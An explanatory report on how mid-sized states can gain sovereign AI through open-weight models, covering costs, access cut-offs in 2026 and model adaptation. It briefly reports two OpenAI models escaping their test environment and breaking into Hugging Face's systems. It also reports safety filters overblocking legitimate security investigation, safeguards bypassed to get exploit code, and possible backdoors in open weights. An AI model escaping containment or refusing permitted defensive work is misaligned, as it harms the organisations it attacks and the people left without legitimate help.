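# Sovereign AI for mid-sized states through open-weight models, and the risk of misuse

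## What sovereign AI and open-weight models are

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence that a state can run, adapt and govern, and that no other state or foreign company can withdraw or change. Very few states can afford to train a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time), and companies in the United States and China make nearly all of them. Most other governments that want such a model buy access from those companies. They can also use the strong models that some developers publish for anyone to download. A ministry can copy one of these, train it further in the national language and run it on its own machines. Criminals and hostile governments can copy it too, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

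### Weights, training and inference

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (three English words make about four tokens). It combines these tokens with billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) compares the weights to knobs that can be turned to improve the predictions.

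Training sets a model's weights. Computers start with random weights, run a passage of text through the model, compare its guess at each next token with the actual one, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this for trillions of tokens. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, learned from almost 13 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times the text of the English Wikipedia. Later models took far more computing. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training computation of any notable model, about 940 septillion calculations (9.4 × 10²⁶). According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-6 Astra's training as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic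 in AI.

Training produces a file that is not especially large. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. At four bytes each, they take up 700 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Anyone with a copy has the product of the training without having paid for it. Much of the argument over open weights is about this gap between the cost of making the file and the cost of copying it.

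Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. The weights stay fixed while the model processes a question and writes its answer one token at a time. A single answer costs very little compared with a training run, but the total cost grows with the number of users, and large models still need specialised chips. An organisation that runs inference on hardware it controls is self-hosting.

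Engineers can also continue training a model that someone else has trained, called the base model. In continued pretraining, they train it on large amounts of new text, such as the newspapers, statutes and books of a national language. Fine-tuning is shorter and shapes how the model behaves or adapts it to a task such as answering letters from taxpayers. Both change the weights, so a state that wants to do either without asking the developer needs its own copy of the weights.

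### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Whether a state can hold a model's weights depends on what the developer publishes. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary that argues for open models, places AI systems along a spectrum, with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT at the closed end. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send questions over the internet and get answers back. The developer can improve the model overnight, but it can also raise the price, retire the version a customer relies on, or cut that customer off. Because every request passes through its systems, the developer can watch for misuse and block it.

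An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Prominent developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France. A user with enough hardware can run the model offline, alter it and keep the copy permanently, and the developer cannot see what the user does with it.

Fully open-source models come with their weights, information about the training data, and the training code. With these, an outside team can check what went into the model and, given enough computing power, train it again. Brookings uses "open-weight" only for models released with their weights but not their methods. The wider sense, which covers any model with published weights, is more useful when the subject is control, since a state can download and run the model in either case. Companies often say "open source" when they have released only the weights.

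Brookings argues that open systems can be the foundation of more secure ones because anyone can scrutinise them. This is only partly true of open-weight models. Officials can test a model's behaviour for as long as they like, but its weights are billions of numbers that do not show which texts it learned from or whether somebody slanted the selection.

### Sovereignty by layer

A working AI service needs more than a model. Policy writers describe its parts as a stack, in which each layer depends on the one below. A common version has five layers: chips, energy and data centres, models, data, and applications. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds what sustains a stack over time, including talent, capital, research and security, which it thinks policy discussions often neglect.

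Chips are the hardest part of AI for a state to control. Nvidia, an American company, supplies around 80% of the world market for AI chips, according to an estimate in *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025). Nvidia designs the chips but does not make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026), and for the most advanced ones it needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. This supply chain lets some states put pressure on others. In May 2025, for example, Malaysia announced that servers with chips from China's Huawei would power its national AI system, but Dale reports that it quickly retracted the plan under pressure from the United States.

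A state can at least insist on having data centres on its own soil, but cost and ownership are obstacles. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, the scale at which the largest companies build, at $38 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 65% of the world cloud market in 2024, and Dale points out that nearly all the large projects European governments present as sovereign are at least partly funded with foreign money. A state has only weak control over a data centre with a foreign owner, even one inside its borders. It also gets only weak control from the "sovereign LLM infrastructure" that Z.ai markets to governments, which combines Chinese models with hardware on the customer's premises. CSET observes that the buyers host their AI locally but still depend on Chinese technology.

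The upper layers are more within a state's reach. Data covers the text a model learns from and the records people feed into it once it is running, and governments hold a lot of both. Applications are the programs that citizens and officials use. Models sit between data and applications, and open weights change a state's position in this layer.

A hypothetical tax office wants a chatbot to answer questions about tax returns. It downloads an open-weight model from a Chinese company, fine-tunes it on the tax code and old correspondence, and runs it on its own server. The office controls the application, the data and its copy of the model, so nobody abroad can switch the chatbot off or alter its answers. But the server contains chips designed in California and made in Taiwan, and an export ban would stop the office from buying more. The model will also slowly go out of date if the Chinese company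 publishes no successor. If the office had subscribed to a closed American model instead, it would probably have had a better chatbot sooner, but a decision in another country could have ended the service the same day. Losing the chip supplier would affect the office more slowly, because the chips it already has would keep working.

Definitions of sovereign AI differ in how much of the stack a country must control. Dale's strict definition requires control over the full life cycle, from collecting data to governing the finished system, "free from dependency on foreign platforms or corporations". By that standard, he concludes, China is arguably the only sovereign nation in AI. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) treats sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that widen a country's room for independent decisions, and judges control of the full stack infeasible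 for almost any country. The two institutions behind the paper, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, take donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which gain when governments settle for interdependence. The institutions state that donors had no influence on the findings, and the chip trade supports the finding that full control is almost always infeasible. CSET calls the usual condition "partial sovereignty". In its advice to Washington, it counts the chips, cloud services and models that allied countries depend on as chokepoints through which the United States can keep those countries close.

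No mid-sized state could meet the strict definition, so it is more useful to treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. One can test it at each layer by asking who could withdraw or change that layer, and how quickly.

### Where the term came from

The idea's roots predate the current wave of AI. China set out a policy of "cyber sovereignty" in a 2010 white paper, and the European Union later made "digital sovereignty" part of its programme for regulating data and online companies. Both policies mainly concerned content and data flows. Dale traces the rise of "sovereign AI" as a concept to European debates about digital sovereignty and data protection around 2020.

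Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made the phrase "sovereign AI" famous. On an earnings call in November 2023, he said the rise of sovereign AI was one reason demand for Nvidia's chips was growing, VentureBeat reported. Three months later, he told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence, according to Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, a post on Nvidia's own blog. BigDATAwire (2024) noted at the time that Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, had already urged countries to have some sovereign capability in AI, including large language models. VentureBeat asked whether the talk of sovereign AI was mostly a way to support a sales pitch. Dale calls Huang's later criticism of Britain for lacking AI infrastructure "somewhat self-serving", because most of the chips in any such infrastructure would be Nvidia's.

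Many governments had reasons beyond the sales pitch to take up the phrase "sovereign AI." American export controls had shown that a supplier state can cut others off from advanced chips. Some in Europe feared that President Trump might use the continent's dependence on American technology against it, and in December 2024 the European Commission appointed its first commissioner for tech sovereignty. Tanner and colleagues list further motives: keeping some of the economic value at home, having models that reflect local language, law and norms, and gaining a say in international rules. Different motives can call for different purchases. For example, a government worried about language needs good text and a model it can adapt, but owning a chip factory would not help with that.

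### Mid-sized states and the price of the frontier

In this report, a mid-sized state is one that has a capable economy and administration but lacks the budget or computing capacity to train a frontier model. Examples are Switzerland, Singapore, Poland and Canada. Population is a poor guide, since Canada has several times as many people as Singapore but is in the same position. Tanner and colleagues class Canada and Singapore as "strategic layer specialists", which are strong in particular layers of the AI stack and depend heavily on other countries for the rest.

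Singapore is among the better funded. Dale put its public commitment in 2025 at more than $743 million over five years, or about $150 million a year, for AI of every kind. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts estimates of training costs from the research organisation Epoch AI. By these estimates, the most expensive frontier training run as of July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. Singapore's five-year commitment would therefore buy a few such runs at best. The estimates are uncertain, cover only hardware and energy, and predate GPT-6 Astra.

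Even this comparison understates the state's disadvantage, because the final training run is a small part of what a model costs to develop. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, more than five times Singapore's five-year sum. Spending has risen steeply since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, for training and other uses, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly Singapore's five-year sum every week.

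Those are the costs for the first developer. Epoch AI adds that if most of the spending goes to exploration, a competitor who learns what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. A state that starts from somebody else's published weights saves even more, because the model is already trained.

### Control and misuse

The tax office example suggests that open weights give a state that could never have trained the model itself a good deal of control at one layer and little at the layers beneath. Much also depends on how good the available models are. A state that relies on open weights has to accept a capability lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. It also has to hope that foreign companies keep publishing their models' weights.

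The same openness can also help people who want to do harm. Developers protect their models with safeguards, measures that stop a model from helping with harm. They train some safeguards into the weights, so that the model refuses certain requests, and place others, such as filters and monitoring, around the service. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer enforce filters and monitoring on copies that others run, and users can train the model to stop refusing.

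Safeguards also have drawbacks, because many abilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Brookings describes a case from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with Anthropic's closed models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they did not distinguish analyzing an attack from launching one. The company made progress with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai that an intruder could also have downloaded.

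Researchers measure the harm from releasing an open model by its marginal risk, which is the harm the release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Even if an attacker can use the model, this risk is small when a search engine or an older model would have served them as well. It can be large when the model is the first publicly downloadable one with some dangerous ability.

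## The options of a state that cannot fund a frontier model

A state that cannot pay for a frontier model has five broad options. It can buy access to foreign closed models, adapt open-weight models and host them itself, train its own smaller model as a fallback, pool money and computing power with other states, or specialise in one part of the AI supply chain and use that position to bargain for access. Much of the writing on this choice concerns "middle powers", a term that includes Germany and Japan as well as mid-sized states.

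*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, recommends four approaches: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the two AI superpowers, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging by using AI from several countries. Alignment largely means buying access from one supplier. A state that hedges would probably buy some closed models and host some open ones.

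### Buying access to closed models

Buying access is the cheapest way to start, and it gives a state the most capable models on sale. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. If the tax office's chatbot reads 2,000 tokens for each enquiry and writes 500 in reply, each answer costs 4.5 cents and a million answers cost $45,000. The state needs no AI chips or research staff, but it controls little beyond its own application and records.

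In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, makes a detailed case for importing AI on a national scale. He has also co-written a plan for the United States to promote AI exports to its allies. He argues that countries will need the best AI because they will use it in competition. A firm with a weaker model could lose business to its rivals. Officials may face a flood of AI-written filings and legal challenges. Attackers will have access to stolen models, near-frontier open models, or closed models they have jailbroken (tricked into ignoring their safeguards). He thinks middle powers cannot build models this good because their most ambitious projects aim at the computing capacity America had a year earlier, and American companies keep adding more.

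The argument depends heavily on the claim about competition, which is convincing for cyber defence but much less so for answering taxpayers' letters. Leicht says only that there are decent odds of needing the very best models in some areas.

He does not think ordinary subscriptions are good enough. AI developers are young companies that keep changing their prices and products, and a foreign customer can rarely enforce terms. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements that supply the state directly and set guarantees for private buyers. He asks them to prepare for dangers of increasing severity:

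- **Higher prices or weaker versions.** A state can protect itself by building software that works with several suppliers' models.
- **Rationing.** Every answer uses chips that the supplier could put to other work, and nobody can stockpile AI as they stockpile oil. Leicht recommends spreading demand over many data centres and suppliers, some of them at home.
- **A complete cut-off.** He recommends secure domestic facilities for national-security work, and a less capable developer in a friendly country to fall back on.

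Leicht considered a cut-off the least likely of these because it would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business, but the United States imposed one a few months later.

### How access failed in 2026

Developers were the first to restrict access to their models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and the company limited it to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, as Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). The members of this programme, Project Glasswing, came from more than 15 countries. OpenAI set up a similar scheme called Daybreak and also restricted GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay on whether middle powers should build their own models. The essay also cites reports that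 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get Mythos. If those reports are correct, he was already treating access to a private company's product as a diplomatic favour.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a model in two versions: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched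 both models off for everyone. Stanciuc wrote in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients that they might have to stop "export" through API calls, which are requests one program sends to another. On that reading, a foreign ministry that queries an American model is importing a controlled good, even though only text crosses the border.

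By Anthropic's account, the evidence behind the order was thin. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise with less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and they found the same vulnerabilities, a result in which Anthropic had an obvious interest. Customers abroad lost the service the same evening, so the speed of the order mattered more to them than its merits.

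Access came back unevenly. The US government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners' access to Mythos 5. Constantin reported that the American firms Dragos and Cisco had kept the older preview after the order, but that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was shut out.

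ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic had promised it, but still had no access to a newer version, 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the negotiations took five months in all and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Britain was better placed because its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

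In November, Anthropic chose to delay training its next model, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous stretch of AI's development safely. A government that had planned a service around the next model would have to wait, even though the delay did not single out foreigners.

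Importing is still a reasonable choice for most purposes. The June interruption lasted 19 days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. A ministry whose software could switch models would have carried on with a slightly weaker one. But having several American suppliers to choose from protects a state only against the decisions of one company, because an order from the US government could cover all of them at once.

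Leicht (2026) revised his view of the risk in *The Moonshot*, written just after the shutdown. He had expected an exporter to weigh the damage before cutting off its allies. He thought that in June, however, the administration was pursuing a domestic cybersecurity concern and did not seriously consider its allies. He concluded that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI", though he still thought negotiated access, backed by some leverage, was the best course available.

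### Adapting open-weight models

A government that ran an open-weight model on its own machines lost nothing in June. It pays for hardware, electricity and engineers rather than per token, and it controls its copy of the model and the records that pass through it. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, HUMAIN, took this approach when it built Arabic models on Meta's open-weight Llama 2.

An open-weight model protects a state from a cut-off, and also lets it train its own copy on confidential material that it would never send to a foreign company. Leicht, who is generally sceptical of second-best models, counts this among their advantages and adds that their existence slightly weakens American developers' bargaining position.

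Self-hosting also lets a state decide what its model will refuse to do. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The fix it made to get the June order lifted blocks still more harmless requests during routine coding. This is a nuisance for most offices, but it can make the product useless for a national cybersecurity agency, whose legitimate work looks very much like an attacker's, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its own break-in.

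*Against Comparative Advantage* argues against relying on open models, even under assumptions that favour them. Developers may stop publishing their best models, for reasons of safety or profit. Even if Chinese companies continue, depending on China is most dangerous for a Western-aligned state in the areas where the best AI matters most, such as defence. A Chinese model may reflect the Communist Party's values or contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, and researchers have no dependable way of finding one. Even if American companies publish too, they will still hold back anything that competes with their own closed products, so open models will trail closed ones.

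This is a good argument against using open models for everything, but a much weaker one against using them for the ordinary work of government. A chatbot that explains tax returns can be some months behind the frontier without much harm, and engineers can limit the damage from a backdoor by restricting what the model can access. If new releases ended, the harm would also come far more slowly than it did with the June order.

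### Training a fallback model

*Against Comparative Advantage* concludes that middle powers should train their own models below the frontier while still seeking access to the best American ones. The essay is an exercise in making the strong case for this view, written by someone who joined the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce when it rejected a "BritGPT" as a poor use of public money.

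The essay's main analogy is with steel. In 1969, the World Bank concluded that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steelmaking. The country lacked iron ore, had limited domestic demand, and lay close to Japan's Nippon Steel, the most efficient producer in the world. The Korean government backed a steelmaker anyway, now called POSCO. By 1981, the Bank was describing POSCO as the world's most efficient steel producer. The essay concludes that a country can create an advantage it did not start with.

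The proposal is a state-backed laboratory supported by domestic companies that would rather not depend on American suppliers. Japan's National Foundation Model Initiative, backed by SoftBank, Sony and Honda, is an example. The laboratory would try to advance open models and would keep a model running for times when foreign access is severely limited. Companies and security services could build specialised systems on it. The laboratory would also help in negotiations, because buyers would have a decent alternative if they were offered a bad price.

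The steel analogy has three weaknesses. POSCO succeeded by overtaking the leaders, and the essay does not propose that a state do this in AI. A steel mill stays useful for decades, but a language model is out of date within a year or two, so the state would have to keep paying for new models. POSCO is also a single success, which is little evidence of how often governments pick well.

Leicht objects that if Washington restricts access to frontier models and those models prove decisive, a model that trails them will not help, and that if access stays open, a state is better off importing them. A fallback model therefore seems useful in neither case.

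The events of 2026 fell between the two. One company's best models were unavailable for 19 days, and ENISA got access months late, to a model one version behind. *Against Comparative Advantage* expects more of these intermediate levels of access, since suppliers can already vary how many tokens a customer gets and how fast answers arrive. It compares this with the F-35 fighter programme, which gives partner countries different tiers of access. A backup has some value in all these cases. Leicht's own *Import Imperatives* recommends that European allies consider keeping France's Mistral as a joint fallback.

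A state does not have to train its own model. A downloaded open-weight model would also have bridged the gap in June, for far less money. Training is worth the extra cost if a state cannot trust any foreign base model or expects developers to stop releasing new ones. Universities and public laboratories can manage a smaller model, as Switzerland's did with Apertus, but trying to keep up with the best open models costs much more. Leicht mentions governments that have put "a couple hundred million" into such ventures.

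Leicht's sharpest warning is about the politics of a national model that will never reach the frontier. Such a model fails slowly, with encouraging progress reports, and the ministers who paid for it do not want to admit the mistake. They may then push their own agencies and companies to use it. Leicht jokes about French civil servants who spend the first five minutes of a meeting on a home-grown substitute for Zoom before giving up and using the phone. He would allow such projects limited support, provided that nobody restricts imports to protect them.

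### Pooling money and computing

States could also share the cost of a frontier model, an idea often called "Airbus for AI" after the aircraft maker that European countries built up together to challenge American dominance. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, makes the economic case by comparing training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it, so partners save most by sharing the cost of training. Each country can then run the finished model on its own machines for its own citizens, and so keep control over sensitive uses.

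Partners may not have to pool their data either. France's national computing agency, GENCI, and the University of Bristol are working on federated learning, in which several sites train one model while each keeps its data on site. According to the article, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers also come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available to the coalition, because it includes any researcher born in Toronto or Paris who now works in San Francisco.

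Leicht estimates that a frontier laboratory controlled by allied democracies would cost $500 billion over four years. The largest item is about 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts.

| Item | Leicht's estimate (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Political support: energy subsidies, payments to host regions and similar | 80 |
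| Staff | 65 |
| Rented and requisitioned computing until the new sites open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and grid | 13 |
| Foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

Leicht says he is no expert on data centres and trusts only the order of magnitude of his estimate. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, 5 to 6 gigawatts would cost $190–228 billion. Leicht's estimate is a third to a half higher, which he attributes to the coalition's inexperience and to others having already reserved much of the supply.

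No mid-sized state could fund this alone. He thinks the most likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees and the United States could offer each of them a better deal for staying out. Members would have to commit most of their money irrevocably.

### What a coalition's computers add up to

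The OECD article argues that mid-sized economies already have, or are building, enough computing power for frontier-scale work. It reports that Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 GPUs and that the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together they would have at least 524,000 chips.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in 2026 on more than 100,000 GPUs. Jupiter, the only one of these European machines that the article describes as already running, has less than a quarter as many. If the gigafactories open on schedule, each of the five could have as many chips as OpenAI used. In principle, a coalition could then train a model of today's frontier size in 2027 or 2028.

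Keeping up is much harder, because the final training run is only a small part of a developer's computing work. The European chips would also be spread across six or more sites, and scientists and companies would be waiting to use them. By Leicht's ratio of chips to power, 524,000 chips would draw about one gigawatt, roughly as much as one data centre of the size the largest American companies build. That is a little over a sixth of the chips in his plan.

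Adding more countries to a coalition would not help much. According to the OECD article, US firms controlled nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing in October 2025, while China had 15% and Europe 5%, leaving about 5% for everyone else. A coalition of every country except the US and China would have had about a tenth of the total, even if every company in those countries had contributed its machines.

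The article responds that a competitive model does not depend on scale alone, citing DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to leading models while spending less. Leicht considers the low training costs quoted for Chinese models very misleading, because they leave out experiments, later stages of training and the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's work. As the article also suggests, a coalition might do well to aim for reliability and trustworthiness instead of the highest scores. But it would then be building a very good fallback, which would require far less than $500 billion.

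Pooling also leaves the coalition dependent on American chips. Leicht thinks Washington might block their sale to a project meant to rival American laboratories. He proposes a "coercion shield", in which the members would respond to a chip embargo by withholding what American AI needs, such as the Dutch machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia would lobby against both embargoes because it would suffer from them. This could work, but it would use up the members' best bargaining asset on a single project. Leicht thinks a frontier model might appear about two years after the launch if all went well, but he does not expect governments to try.

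Companies have pooled resources on a smaller scale. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, acquired Germany's Aleph Alpha in 2026. *Against Comparative Advantage* describes the deal as an example of the consolidation that happens when domestic companies struggle against the American leaders, and as a way to gather scarce talent and computing. By June, Leicht was listing the two as one organisation, which he rated, like Mistral, as a valuable concentration of talent that had come nowhere near the frontier. A merger needs no treaty and can go ahead much faster than a consortium of governments. But shareholders still make the decisions, and they may one day prefer to sell, as the owners of Britain's DeepMind did to Google in 2014.

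### Specialising and bargaining

A state can leave models to others and make itself hard to replace elsewhere in the supply chain. The Netherlands, home of ASML, has the best position of any mid-sized state. A state that chooses this option pays for research, workforce training and perhaps subsidies, in an industry that may well recoup these costs. It gains control of one layer of the supply chain but not of the models, which it must obtain by agreement.

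This option is appealing because the country does not have to race richer competitors. It invests in something it already does well, and at worst ends up with a profitable industry that has little diplomatic value. The speciality need not be as rare as ASML's. Leicht mentions Australia, Canada and Norway as attractive places to host data centres, and the United Arab Emirates used its capital and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres.

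*Against Comparative Advantage* points out that withholding a vital good gives a country leverage only if it can endure the response. The United States could answer a Dutch embargo by restricting other technology or applying pressure over trade and defence, and it holds more chokepoints than any mid-sized state. Leicht agrees that threatening an embargo is of limited use in normal times, but he thinks such threats become credible when a whole coalition makes them and asks for something modest, such as the continued sale of chips.

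A state can avoid this problem by offering its speciality in exchange for a long-term contract for model access, as the Emirates did with energy and sites, without threatening to withhold anything. But an export order overrides a company's promise, as became clear in June. A state with no speciality also cannot create one quickly. Taiwan's TSMC, for example, has been making chips since 1987.

### How the options compare

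The proposals are closer than their titles suggest. Leicht wants to import frontier AI and keep some less capable systems at home. *Against Comparative Advantage* calls for a national model but still gives priority to access to American ones. They differ mainly over how much to spend on the backup, and the right amount depends on how long and how complete a cut-off a state thinks it should prepare for. Open weights make a modest backup affordable even for a state that expects only short interruptions.

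The costs and times below are rough, and assume that the state can buy the chips it needs.

| Option | Cost to the state | Capability | Control | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | Low at first; grows with use | The best on sale, though suppliers may withhold the newest | Little; the supplier or its government can end the service | Days for a subscription, months for a negotiated agreement |
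| Adapt and self-host open-weight models | Hardware, power and engineers | Behind the frontier | Strong over the model and data; none over future releases | Weeks to months |
| Train a fallback model | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars, with more for each successor | At best close to the leading open models | Strong over the model, its data and its training | A year or more |
| Pool with other states | About $500 billion in total for an attempt at the frontier; much less for a shared fallback | Frontier, if everything goes well | Shared with the other members; exposed to a block on chips | At least two years after launch |
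| Specialise and bargain | Varies; the industry may pay for itself | Whatever the state can negotiate | Strong over one layer; none over the models | Immediate with an existing strength, decades without one |

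## Making a national model: adapting an open base or training from scratch

A state can build a national model by adapting weights that somebody else has trained or by training its own from scratch. The Sovereign AI Index, run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, tracks government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, including both kinds of model. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) put the total at 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Most pay for data centres and computing, and about a third make models.

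Adapting an open base is more common than training from scratch. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the index's main page, lists 25 model projects with a named base, 14 of which used Meta's Llama. Mistral's models and Google's Gemma tie for second. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates used Alibaba's Qwen, although only Singapore had used it before 2025.

CNAS reports that about 40% of model projects train from scratch, the highest share so far, and attributes the growth to governments' fear of being cut off. The index page lists 21 such projects out of about 63, or about a third. Teams that do not disclose their methods may account for the difference. The index also includes projects that have not yet produced anything. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot AI's Kimi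 K3. CNAS judges that all the from-scratch models lag far behind the frontier.

### Choosing a base and reading its licence

A state needs a base model small enough that it can afford to run it. A team should test the candidates that meet this limit in the national language, because scores on English tests are a poor guide to how well a model writes in, for example, Bulgarian.

The licence matters as much as the scores, because it usually carries over to whatever the team makes. Pablo Chavez, a co-author of the index, looked at 50 national model projects in consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* and found 26 with permissive licences and 11 with restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers Apertus and some Qwen models, lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds rights from companies based in the European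 Union. A team that doesn't check the terms before starting may build a model that its own country's firms cannot use.

Developers often publish a model at two stages, before and after they fine-tune it for conversation. The earlier version is better for further training on large amounts of new text, but the team adapting it must then teach it to converse. The later version already answers questions, but heavy further training tends to damage that ability.

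AI Singapore, a state programme, trained the first small SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023 to serve the languages of Southeast Asia, but has since built versions on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), Leslie Teo of AI Singapore says the team chose Apertus because researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model. Ukraine's digital ministry and the mobile operator Kyivstar chose Gemma for their national model, and Poland's PLLuM is based wholly or partly on Mistral's models.

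One advantage of Singapore's approach is that its regional text collections, test questions and trained staff remain useful when a better base model appears, even if the new model replaces the weights of earlier versions.

### Extending the tokenizer

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list. Developers compile the list from the text they have most of, usually English, so a common English word takes one token, while a Ukrainian or Finnish word may be split into several. Each piece takes about as much computing to process as a whole English word. Answers in a language whose words are split this way therefore take longer and cost more, and less text fits into the model's context window, the amount it can process at once.

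In *Apertus*, the technical report on the first Swiss model, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) compared the tokenizers of four model families on 55 languages. Among other things, they measured how many tokens a word takes and how unequal token counts are across languages. They chose a Mistral tokenizer with 131,072 entries because its token counts were the most equal across languages and its vocabulary was half the size of its closest competitor's.

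A team adapting a finished model cannot simply switch tokenizers, because the model's weights are tied to the old tokenizer's list of word pieces, but it can add entries to that list. In the larger Apertus model, each entry has 8,192 weights for reading and another 8,192 for writing, so 30,000 new Ukrainian word pieces would add about 490 million weights, or 0.7% of the model. The new weights initially contain no information about the language, so engineers often set each new entry to the average of the old pieces it replaces, then refine it through further training. If they have too little text for that training, the model can end up writing the language worse than before. A team whose base model already handles the language tolerably may do better to keep the original tokenizer.

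The Swiss team used the same technique to let its model process images and sound. The team added some 135,000 entries that stand for image and sound fragments (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026). The model then needed trillions of tokens of further training to learn to use them.

### Continued pretraining on national text

Next, the team gathers national text, removes duplicates, spam and personal details, and continues training the base model on what is left. This might typically be 100 billion tokens, or about 75 billion English words. Many languages have far less digital text than that.

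The main danger in adapting an open model is that it loses skills it already had. All its skills depend on the same weights, so an update that improves its Polish also changes the weights it uses for algebra. If the new text contains no algebra, training will not reveal the decline. Engineers therefore mix in English, mathematics and computer code, keep the updates small, and retest the old skills during training. Most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data, so a team has to guess at a mixture that resembles the original. A team that starts from Apertus can download the original data.

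The size of the corrections, known as the learning rate, causes a related problem. Developers usually lower it towards zero at the end of training, which settles the model. When a second team raises it again to train the model on new material, it disrupts what the model learned earlier. Hernández-Cano and colleagues held the rate steady for most of their run, partly so that they could continue training later without this disruption. They had planned to train on 9 trillion tokens and were able to continue to 15 trillion.

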